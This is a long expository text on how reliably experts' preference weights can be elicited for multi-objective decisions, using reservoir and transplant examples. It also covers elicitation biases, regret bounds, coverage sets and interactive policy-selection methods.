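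An average can also select a policy that is nobody's first choice. Suppose one reservoir expert puts a weight of 0.2 on energy and another puts 0.8. The first prefers policy C and the second prefers policy A, but the average weight of 0.5 selects B, which both rank second. B may be a good compromise, but somebody who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether the experts disagreed or both wanted B. Zilberstein and colleagues accept that averaging is only one option and suggest that later work could use rules that are fairer or harder to manipulate.

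The queries also deliberately used hypothetical systems, so that the utility function would remain usable as conditions change. In the example query, 53.5% or 67.4% of patients without a transplant survived the year, whereas about 87% did under every policy in the test. The current rules' 4.53 life-years per donor were below the bottom of the scale, so no respondent judged a system with so few. These differences don't matter if preferences are linear, because the weights are then the same everywhere. But a respondent who would give up a lot to raise survival from 53% might give up much less to raise it from 87%, and a single weight cannot represent both preferences.

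## How reliable are experts' answers?

In the heart study, the fitted weighted sums predicted four-fifths of the respondents' clear answers. A weighted sum may be the wrong form for some respondents, and some might have answered differently on another day or if asked in a different way. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested how much answers vary with the day and the way a question is asked by questioning the same people more than once.

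### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

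The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. On the three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided the participants, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time, where random answering would give about 50%. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and their errors are independent, they will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice.

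Careless clicking does not explain why participants sometimes answered the same question differently. They had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). How consistently a participant answered was related to how close the two patients were under that participant's fitted weights, with a correlation of 0.43 on the three divisive pairs.

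Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs, so roughly half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to so few answers.

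Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found similar instability in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Over three to five sessions, 404 people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on eight features that included past drinking and violent crimes. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a neural network on each person's answers. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

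These figures could understate the problem, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. Neither study included doctors, and both research teams say doctors' answers might differ.

### Sure outcomes and gambles

Random changes of mind would tend to cancel out over many questions, but other errors push the answers in one direction. The best-known example is a discrepancy between the two standard ways of measuring a utility curve. With certainty equivalents, the expert names a sure result, and with standard gambles, the expert names a probability. An expert who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would produce the same curve with both methods.

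In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran four experiments that tested whether people's answers were consistent by building each person's second question from their first answer. In a reservoir version, an expert might say that a sure 200 gigawatt-hours is as good as a coin toss between 0 and 500. The analyst later asks what chance of 500, rather than 0, would make the gamble as good as a sure 200. The only consistent answer is 50%, even for someone who misjudges probabilities, as long as they misjudge a coin toss the same way both times.

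People did not answer consistently. The probability questions led to systematically higher utilities, as Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) summarise in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*. In the reservoir version, this would mean that the expert asks for a chance above 50% before giving up the sure 200.

One explanation is that people value a sure thing partly because it is sure. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested a simple model that multiplies the utility of any certain outcome by a fixed factor. Suppose the reservoir expert's true scaling constants are 0.4 for energy and 0.3 for irrigation, and that certainty makes an outcome feel 25% better. The expert compares a sure year of full energy and dry fields, which feels like 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, with a gamble worth p. They are indifferent at p = 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the measured constant for irrigation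 likewise rises from 0.3 to 0.375.

The two constants now sum to 0.875 instead of 0.7, so the coefficient on the product term in the utility function falls from 0.3 to 0.125. The analyst would conclude that the expert cares much less about having energy and irrigation together than they really do. Here, that error is just enough to put policy A ahead of B.

### Measuring a curve without trusting the probabilities

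Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way round the problem, the trade-off method. The expert compares two gambles on the same event and never considers a sure outcome. For the reservoir, the event could be a wet spring:

| | Energy if the spring is wet | Energy if the spring is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 150 | 100 |
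| Plan 2 | X | 50 |

The expert names the X that makes the plans equally good, say 220 gigawatt-hours. The analyst then puts 220 in place of 150 and repeats the question, and this time the expert says 300. If P is the probability of a wet spring, the two answers imply

P·[u(220) − u(150)] = (1 − P)·[u(100) − u(50)]

P·[u(300) − u(220)] = (1 − P)·[u(100) − u(50)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the steps from 150 to 220 and from 220 to 300 are worth the same. The analyst can extend the sequence with more questions and draw the curve through equally spaced utilities. P cancels, so neither the analyst nor the expert needs to know it. If the expert gives a wet spring too much or too little weight, the distorted weight also cancels, provided it is the same in both questions.

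Wakker and Deneffe compared the three methods in an experiment on survival. Of the 54 participants, 24 were medical residents and the others were students. The researchers kept 41 people's answers. Participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. Starting from 6 years, the survival times separated by steps of equal value averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. In a second experiment, on investments, the researchers kept 36 people's answers.

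The table shows the average answers as utilities, with the start of each sequence set to 0 and the end to 1. For the certainty equivalents, the values are linear interpolations between the measured points.

| Outcome | Trade-off method | Certainty equivalents | Standard gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 years | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 years | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 years | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
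| Money, 24% of the range | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Money, 48% of the range | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Money, 73% of the range | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The same 11.3 years of life had a utility of 0.25 or 0.54, depending on the type of question. For money, the utilities from the trade-off method and certainty equivalents did not differ significantly, but standard gambles again gave higher utilities. The medical residents' answers about survival did not differ significantly from the students', but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

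The experiment doesn't prove that the trade-off column is the correct one. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, because the later questions used the results, so the order may have affected the answers. The trade-off questions are also harder. The researchers had to drop 13 of the 54 people in the survival experiment, five of them because their answers implied that they preferred less life to more. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake carries through the whole curve. The method as described measures the curve for one objective, so the analyst still needs other questions to find the scaling constants.

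*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) proposes a smaller change to the standard gamble for finding the constants, which is to compare two lotteries. Instead of a sure year of full energy and dry fields, the reservoir expert considers a 35% chance of such a year and a 65% chance of the worst year. The analyst asks what chance of the best year, with the worst year otherwise, would be equally good. If the expert says 14%, the energy constant is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. Neither option is certain, so certainty cannot inflate the answer. But dividing by 0.35 magnifies mistakes. If the expert says 16% instead of 14%, the constant rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

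Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this type of question and four others. In five sessions at least a week apart, 65 economics students in Murcia valued two states of ill health. Their answers clearly violated expected utility when one option was certain, but the researchers found no violations when both options were risky.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

An analyst who already has standard-gamble answers can try to remove the bias with a formula. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) recommends this when the analyst cannot go back and discuss the inconsistencies with the person. The formula is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people actually choose. In this model, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains,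 and distort probabilities.

In a standard gamble, the sure outcome is the natural reference point. If its utility is u, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u otherwise. The expert is indifferent when the two balance:

w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Here λ says how much more losses count than gains, and w⁺ and w⁻ turn probabilities into the weights that people give to gains and losses. Solving for u gives

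u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)]

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25, along with curves for w⁺ and w⁻ that exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. With these values, the formula converts a stated probability of 0.9 to a utility of 0.65, and 0.4 to 0.24. Nearly all of the change at 0.4 comes from loss aversion, since the formula would give 0.23 without any distortion of probabilities.

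A correction this large can change what an interview appears to show. It lowers Keshavan Nair's answer, which fixed the size of all ten constants at Woodward-Clyde, from 0.67 to 0.40. If the ratios between the constants stay the same, their sum falls from 4.5 to 2.7. That is still well above 1, so Keeney's conclusion that one strength could make up for other weaknesses still holds.

In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between certainty equivalents and standard gambles. The standard parameters do not work everywhere, though. Applying them to Wakker and Deneffe's average answers gives the following utilities:

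| Outcome | Trade-off method | Standard gamble | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 years | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 17.0 years | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 23.1 years | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Money, 24% of the range | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Money, 48% of the range | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Money, 73% of the range | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The correction reduces the average distance from the trade-off utilities from 0.20 to 0.09 for survival, but increases it from 0.07 to 0.15 for money. Correcting averages is cruder than correcting each person's answers, but the table shows the risk of borrowing parameters from other people and other topics. Correction also failed in *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* (Bleichrodt, 2001), where one-stage gambles and equivalent two-stage gambles gave different utilities, and correcting for distorted probabilities made the difference larger.

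An analyst could estimate the parameters for each expert, but Bleichrodt and colleagues note that this takes time. They suggest that asking about pairs of lotteries instead may be easier.

### Weights that hardly respond to the range

Experts also make errors when they answer questions about weights, even though these questions need no probabilities. An objective's weight should shrink when the range of that objective shrinks. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that people adjusted their weights too little. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

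The size of the adjustment can be expressed as an index, which is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The type of question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three types, for which Monat gives these values:

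| Question | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| How important is each objective? | 0.12 |
| How valuable is each swing from worst to best? | 0.62 |
| How much of one objective would you give up for another? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

When the analyst redrew the reservoir's irrigation scale in the earlier example, the weight on energy should have risen from 0.5 to 0.61. An expert who raised the weight only a third of the way would leave B and C nearly tied, although B should be clearly ahead.

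In Monat's example, a buyer compares three cars priced within $200 of each other and gives price a weight of 0.7. The Cavalier is the cheapest, but the Accord is the best in every other respect. If the price scale covers only these three cars, the $200 difference spans the whole scale. If the buyer doesn't adjust the weights for this narrow range, the Cavalier wins by 7 points to 3. If the buyer adjusts them fully, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With weights that match Fischer's index of 0.62 for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

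Monat lets the decision maker set the ends of each scale at the best and worst values they can imagine, and then uses ordinary importance weights. This avoids magnifying trivial differences. But the weights are right only if the decision maker has those ends in mind when judging importance, and the analyst can't check that without asking about a trade-off.

### Splitting an objective

How the analyst divides the objectives also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the same three objectives, split into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights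 from people's judgements of whole alternatives.

Suppose the reservoir expert gives energy 100 points and irrigation 80, which gives irrigation 44% of the total weight. The analyst then splits irrigation into summer and autumn deliveries. To stay consistent, the expert would have to divide the 80 points between them. If the expert instead gives summer 60 and autumn 50, because each sounds fairly important, irrigation's share rises to 52%.

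It is less clear how often individuals make this error. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups don't describe individual behaviour and tend towards equal weights anyway, which would favour whichever objective has more parts. The later *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found experimentally that splitting could raise or lower a weight. It attributes this to people's numbers mainly reflecting how they rank the attributes, and only partly the strength of their preferences.

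Three of the heart study's six objectives were transplant rates, and together they received 31% of the weight. A single objective for access might have received less. However, the respondents compared whole systems, which should have reduced the bias from splitting one objective into several.

### Choosing and matching

An analyst can learn a trade-off by matching, where the expert fills in a missing number to make two options equally good, or by choice, where the expert picks between complete options. Keeney mostly used matching with Nair, while most query programs use choice. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) examines why the two methods can give different answers. When choosing, people tend to favour the option that is better on the most prominent objective, perhaps because that choice is easier to defend.

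In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022), Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues tested this on experts as well as the public. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients would die within a year without treatment. One treatment cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other was identical except that it killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. A participant who wrote 1.1 million was willing to spend an extra 100 million kronor across the group to prevent ten deaths, or 10 million per death.

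Later in the survey, participants saw the two treatments again, with their own figure filled in, and had to choose. If they were really indifferent, about half might be expected to choose each treatment. The table shows the share who chose the safer one in this scenario and in a similar one about back surgery with a risk of paralysis:

| | Cancer | Back surgery |
|---|---|---|
| General public in Sweden | 90% | 94% |
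| Experts on priority setting | 81% | 86% |
| Experts with practical or research experience of it | 82% | 87% |

The 126 experts came from the mailing list of an international society for health priorities. They were only slightly less inconsistent than the public, and experience made no visible difference.

The percentages measure how common the effect is, not how strong it is. Someone who is indifferent between two options may always choose the safer one to break the tie, and then even a small increase in its cost would change the choice. Persson and colleagues expect that only a large increase would do so, but they did not test this. One option also always had zero risk, which may attract people more than a reduction from 2% to 1% would. Still, if the effect is more than a tie-break, a program that learns from choices will give dam safety a larger weight than an analyst who uses matching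 will.

There is little other evidence about how reliable experts' answers are. The medical residents in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment were still in training, and the Amsterdam traffic study had only two experts. The kidney experiments don't show how often a transplant surgeon would give the same answer two weeks later, or how consistent a water manager would be. Experts know more about the consequences, which should reduce some errors, but a water manager can know how a drought affects crops without knowing how many gigawatt-hours to give up to prevent one.

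### A noisy function or no function yet

One interpretation of this is that the expert has a stable utility function but reports it with errors. Another, which the psychologist Paul Slovic set out in a 1995 article on the construction of preference, is that people often have no ready-made preference about unfamiliar trade-offs. They work one out when asked, and the wording of the question affects the result.

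If the expert already has a utility function and the answers are imperfect measurements of it, fitting the function is an ordinary estimation problem. More answers improve the estimate, provided the errors are random or the analyst can correct for them. If the expert instead forms preferences while answering, asking about more standard gambles may only show more precisely how the expert responds to that kind of question. The fitted function can still be useful as something the expert and the analyst built together, but its authority then depends on whether the expert still endorses it after seeing what it implies and where the answers conflict.

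Some of the evidence is consistent with experts having a stable utility function but reporting it with random error. People in the kidney studies gave inconsistent answers mainly about patients they rated about equally, which is where random errors should change the most answers. Even the systematic gap between certainty equivalents and standard gambles could arise from a stable function if loss aversion distorts the reports predictably. The insensitivity to ranges may come partly from misunderstanding the question, since someone who says how important irrigation is may be thinking of irrigation in general. The index rises from 0.12 to above 0.6 when the question makes the range matter.

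Splitting effects and reversals between choice and matching are harder to explain this way, because the outcomes stay the same and only the description or the task changes. An analyst could correct for each effect separately, but a model with a different correction for every type of question gives no basis for deciding which type reveals the expert's real preference.

The kidney data also do not show whether earlier or later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired and took shortcuts, or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

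A long interview is therefore safer than a short automatic questionnaire. Keeney showed Nair the implications of his answers and let him revise them, which makes sense on either interpretation. A program that asks 40 pairwise questions and then fits a function relies much more on the first interpretation.

### Repeating questions and modelling the errors

Repeating questions is the simplest protection against random errors. If an expert gives their usual answer 86% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time, and the majority of five 98%. Repetition helps most with close calls, which are also the comparisons that locate the boundary between one policy and another. A cutting-plane program selects these near-ties by design, so it collects many of the expert's least stable answers.

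Repeated questions also show how much noise to assume. The kidney researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log of the odds of choosing patient x over patient y equals the difference in their scores:

log[P(x) / P(y)] = β·(x − y)

Here β is the list of weights, and x and y are the patients' features. An 86% majority corresponds to a score difference of about 1.8. Bayesian query programs often use a similar model with normally distributed errors, in which the same majority corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.5 times the noise level σ.

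Suppose the reservoir expert, whose true weight on energy is 0.47, prefers (0.8, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) in 86% of repetitions. The two options differ in utility by 0.023, so the noise level σ is about 0.015. A program that assumed a noise level of 0.1 would have treated these answers as almost uninformative. If the expert instead chose at random, the program should barely change its estimate of the weight after any single answer of this kind.

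A changed answer is not always an error. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an expert who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each time without any change in preference. If the expert can answer "too close to call", the program can record a near-tie instead of a spurious preference. The choice still matters to the patients, so somebody has to decide how to treat such cases.

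Repeating questions or modelling noise doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer in the same direction. An expert who adds 25% to the value of outcomes that are certain every time will look perfectly consistent. To detect this, the analyst has to measure the same quantity with different types of question. When Keeney checked Nair's curve for retained earnings, the two types agreed, which is reassuring, although Nair may have remembered his earlier answers. If the results disagree, averaging them is justified only when there is reason to think that the biases are opposite and about equally large. In the survival experiment, certainty equivalents and standard gambles both gave higher utilities than the trade-off method, so if the trade-off utilities were right, the average of the other two would also have been too high.

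## What does an error in the utility function cost, and when is a set of policies safer?

Careful questioning reduces the errors in an expert's answers but does not remove them, so the fitted weights are usually somewhat wrong. An error matters only if it makes the optimiser pick a different policy. The loss is then the regret of that policy under the expert's true utility function. When the utility function is a weighted sum, a short calculation gives an upper bound on this regret.

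### A bound on the loss

Let w be the expert's true weights and ŵ the elicited ones. V* is the value vector of the best policy under w, and V̂ that of the best policy under ŵ, which the operator will actually use. The loss is

w·(V* − V̂) = (w − ŵ)·(V* − V̂) + ŵ·(V* − V̂)

The last term is never positive, because V̂ has the highest score under the elicited weights. The term before it is at most the product of the two lists' lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Therefore

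loss ≤ |w − ŵ| × |V* − V̂|

In words, the loss is at most the distance between the true and elicited weights times the distance between the two policies' value vectors. Here are two examples for the reservoir:

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| True weight on energy | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Elicited weight on energy | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Best policy | B | C |
| Policy chosen | A | A |
| Distance between the weights | 0.085 | 0.707 |
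| Distance between the value vectors | 0.461 | 0.955 |
| Bound on the loss | 0.039 | 0.675 |
| Actual loss | 0.025 | 0.515 |

With a true weight of 0.50, an elicited weight of 0.95 would also have led to a loss of 0.025, because the optimiser would still have picked A. Once it has picked A instead of B, the loss depends only on how far the true weight lies below 0.54, where A and B tie. A small error can change the policy only if the true weight is close to a tie like this, where the two policies are almost equally good. Suppose the true weight is 0.50 and the elicited one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The optimiser then picks the wrong policy 45% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.015.

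A small loss for the expert can be a large one for others. Going from B to A cuts irrigation from 0.65 to 0.30. An expert with a weight of 0.50 thinks the extra energy nearly makes up for this, but the farmers may disagree.

In the heart study, with all six results on the 0-to-1 scale, the greedy and optimised policies are only about 0.11 apart, and the optimised one leads by 0.011. By the bound, the average weights would have to be off by a distance of about 0.1 before the greedy policy could overtake it. Three of the six weights varied between respondents by more than that, so the ranking is fairly safe for the average weights but not for every individual's.

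If the utility function might have the wrong form, a cruder bound applies. Suppose the elicited function is off by at most ε for every policy. It can overestimate the chosen policy's utility by ε and underestimate the best policy's by ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. In the reservoir interview, replacing the multiplicative function with a weighted sum led to choosing policy A instead of B, a loss of 0.021 in utility.

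### Flat maxima and equal weights

The loss shrinks much faster as the error gets smaller when there are many policies close together. Suppose the reservoir had a policy for every pair of scores whose squares add up to 1, and the weights were scaled so that their squares also add up to 1. The best policy's scores would then equal the weights, so an error in the weights would move the policy by the same distance. The bound would be the square of the error and the actual loss half of that, so an error of 0.1 would reduce utility by only 0.005.

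The decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called this insensitivity a flat maximum. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used it to explain why crude weights predict so well. In one of his examples, 80 people predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighted sums of the measures reached 0.51 with random weights of the correct sign, 0.60 with equal weights, and 0.57 with weights fitted by regression and tested on new data. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) regards such insensitivity as useful because it lets people choose whichever model is cheapest to develop and easiest to use.

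Dawes notes that the result generally holds only if the variables are not negatively correlated, so a reservoir operator cannot assume that equal weights can replace the interview. When two variables are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a sum that counts the second twice. Among policies A, B and C, energy and irrigation have a correlation of −0.99, and the same two sums have a correlation of −0.93 and rank the policies in opposite orders. Discarding dominated policies tends to produce negative correlations like this, because the remaining policies can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another.

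Dawes recounts how equal weights helped settle a dispute over police bullets in Denver in 1974. The police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop a person from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three objectives: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet that ranked first had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it.

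Only eight bullets were undominated, so any sensible weights would have selected one of those eight. Much of the improvement came from dropping a dominated bullet, which required no agreement on weights. The choice among the eight depended on the weights, and the equal weights used were a compromise, with no evidence that they matched anyone's preferences.

Even a small error can greatly reduce utility if the utility function has a step. Suppose the farmers' contracts require an irrigation score of at least 0.65, and missing this target lowers utility by 0.5. An analyst who records the minimum as 0.60 may recommend a policy that delivers 0.62. The error of 0.05 then lowers utility by about 0.5, minus whatever the extra energy is worth.

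### Computing the policies first

A program can instead compute a coverage set and let the expert choose from it. If the utility function is linear, optimistic linear support can find the set by solving the weighted-sum problem several times. For the reservoir, optimising at weights of 0 and 1 finds C and A. These tie at a weight of 0.48, so the program optimises at that weight and finds B, which beats both. B ties with C at 0.43 and with A at 0.54. Optimising at these two weights finds nothing better, so the set is complete after five runs. Hayes and colleagues trace this method to an algorithm for planning when the state is partly hidden. If the operator may mix policies at random, the same set is also enough under SER for any non-linear utility function that increases with every objective.

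Roijers and colleagues argue that hypothetical trade-offs are harder to judge than actual alternatives. They accept that an analyst can put a number on almost anything. For example, the fall in nearby house prices could measure the harm done by a train line that spoils a view. But they object that this forces people to express their preferences in an inconvenient and unnatural way. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) add in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* that people often construct their preferences only when they have to choose. If so, an expert who sees A, B and C may form a more considered preference than one who sees only invented outcomes.

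It is also hard to predict results from the weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power does not double the power output. In the reservoir example, raising the weight on energy from 0.53 to 0.55 increases energy by half and cuts irrigation by more than half, but raising it further, from 0.55 to 1, changes nothing.

Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, makes a similar case about beliefs. A retailer may believe that a store manager's past choice of products was close to optimal without being able to say how close. Sturt's method gives the retailer a menu of policies without requiring an estimate of how close the choice was. Each policy comes with a curve showing the performance it guarantees for every possible gap between the manager's choice and the optimum. This avoids false precision, but the retailer still has to judge which gaps are plausible.

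### Inverse preference elicitation

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, object that a single recommendation hides how close a person is to a boundary. Near a boundary, two treatments are about equally good, and a doctor could reasonably decide between them on the dosing schedule or the price. Their method, inverse preference elicitation, starts with the actions and works out which preferences make each of them best:

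1. Start with the last decision. The expected value of each action is a straight line when plotted against the weight.
2. Find the highest line at every weight. The boundaries are the weights at which a different line becomes the highest.
3. Go back one decision. For each action, average the best later values over the possible next states and add the immediate reward. The result is a chain of straight pieces.
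4. Find the highest chain at every weight, and report the range in which each action is best. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the first decision.

In their small example, four actions score (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4) on two objectives. The first action is best when the weight on the second objective is below 0.43, the second action when it is between 0.43 and 0.75, and the third action when it is above 0.75. The fourth action is never best, so nobody needs to consider it.

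The method also works for the reservoir with two seasons, where the operator decides in spring whether to store water or run the turbines. With a weight of w on energy, storing is worth 0.6 − 0.2w over the year and running the turbines is worth 0.32 + 0.34w, so storing is best when w is below about 0.52. An ordinary optimiser with a weight of 0.5 would return only "store". With the range, the operator can see that a slightly higher weight would reverse the advice.

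Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month American trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients first received one of five drugs at random. Those who stopped because the drug did not work or had unacceptable side effects could switch to a second drug, again chosen at random from a list that depended on the reason. The researchers scored symptoms and body mass index at the end of treatment as percentiles, with higher scores for milder symptoms and lower weight. They used regression to predict these scores from each patient's earlier symptoms and treatment. The results were as follows:

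| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only body weight counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor control of symptoms | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (analysed as one option) | None |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are milder | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

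For patients whose symptoms had been poorly controlled, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about weight. But clozapine is much more toxic than the other drugs, and a doctor would have to consider this separately because neither score measured it directly. For patients who had experienced side effects, risperidone was best for intermediate preferences.

The researchers then added quality of life as a third objective. For a given weight on body mass, the recommendation after side effects usually did not depend on how the patient divided the rest between symptoms and quality of life, probably because the two are correlated. A doctor would therefore mainly need to know how much the patient minds gaining weight. With quality of life included, each of the five options for the first drug was best for some patients and preferences, but quetiapine was still never best as a second drug after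 side effects. Whether a drug is worth keeping on the list can therefore depend on which objectives the analysis includes.

The ranges, like the weights, depend on the scales. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-mass score by 50, the same three drugs appeared in the same order, but the ranges for two of them became very narrow and close to zero. A program that tried only evenly spaced weights might have missed risperidone.

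The analysis did not correct for missing data or measure the uncertainty of the recommendations, so a drug that looks dominated might be best for some patients in a larger trial. The calculation also grows quickly, because with two or three objectives, each extra stage of treatment can multiply the number of straight pieces by the number of patients times the number of drugs. The paper left open whether exact methods are practical for more than three objectives.

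The method still requires elicitation to decide which range the patient or expert belongs in, but it shows which question to ask. At the reservoir's boundary of 0.52, a gain of 0.1 in energy offsets a loss of about 0.108 in irrigation. An operator who would accept that exchange should run the turbines, and one who would refuse it should store the water.

### Long menus

Coverage sets tend to grow with the number of objectives. According to Osika and colleagues, a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and analysing the trade-offs among as few as three or four objectives can overwhelm people. Charts help less as objectives are added, because plotting every pair takes 6 charts for four objectives and 55 for the eleven in the Amsterdam traffic study. Highlighting the best policy for each objective makes a chart easier to read but draws attention to extremes such as A and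 C, which may suit nobody.

Showing people the alternatives first can also distort the discussion. In Denver, both sides began by arguing for particular bullets, so policymakers and ballistics experts were each making poor judgments in the other's field. Asking first what a bullet should achieve separated that policy question from the technical question of how each bullet performs. Similarly, a farmers' representative who has already seen that C delivers the most water has a reason to overstate how much irrigation matters.

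In some systems, the user never selects a policy. A car's clutch controller, for example, has to work as delivered, without the driver choosing from a Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues note that a system learning while it operates needs weights from its first step, because it cannot choose an action without them.

If nobody can supply weights or study a menu, the engineer can look for one policy that is acceptable under all weights. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, compares each option's utility with the highest achievable at the same weights and selects the undominated option whose worst ratio is highest. The worst ratio always occurs when a single objective has all the weight, so it is easy to calculate:

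| Policy | Energy as a share of the highest | Irrigation as a share of the highest | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.67** |
| C | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |

B achieves at least two-thirds of the highest possible utility whatever the expert's weights are. Minimax regret also selects B before any questions are asked. The ratio depends on where each scale starts, though not on its units. If the engineer set the zero point for irrigation at 0.3, the guarantee for B would fall to 0.54. The method is also cautious by design. For an expert with a weight of 0.1 on energy, B is 0.23 worse than C, and one question could have revealed this.

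### Alternating between optimisation and questions

Interactive methods avoid both a long interview and a long list of policies to compare. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes two types. Interactive selection computes the Pareto front first and then guides the user through it. Interactive search asks the user for feedback during the optimisation, which saves computation but can tire the user because it takes many rounds.

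E-NAUTILUS, an interactive selection method, is designed to make trade-offs less painful. It starts near the worst results on every objective and offers several points that improve on all of them. The user picks one, and the program offers points that are better still on every objective, until the user reaches the front. The user never has to give up a gain, but each choice rules out some policies.

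Zeng adapted this idea to interactive search. The program first trains several policies with evenly spread weights. The user picks a favourite from the current front, and the program sets a limit slightly below the favourite's result on each objective. It continues training only from policies that meet all the limits, shows the user the new front, and repeats. Users who change their minds can return to an older policy outside the limits.

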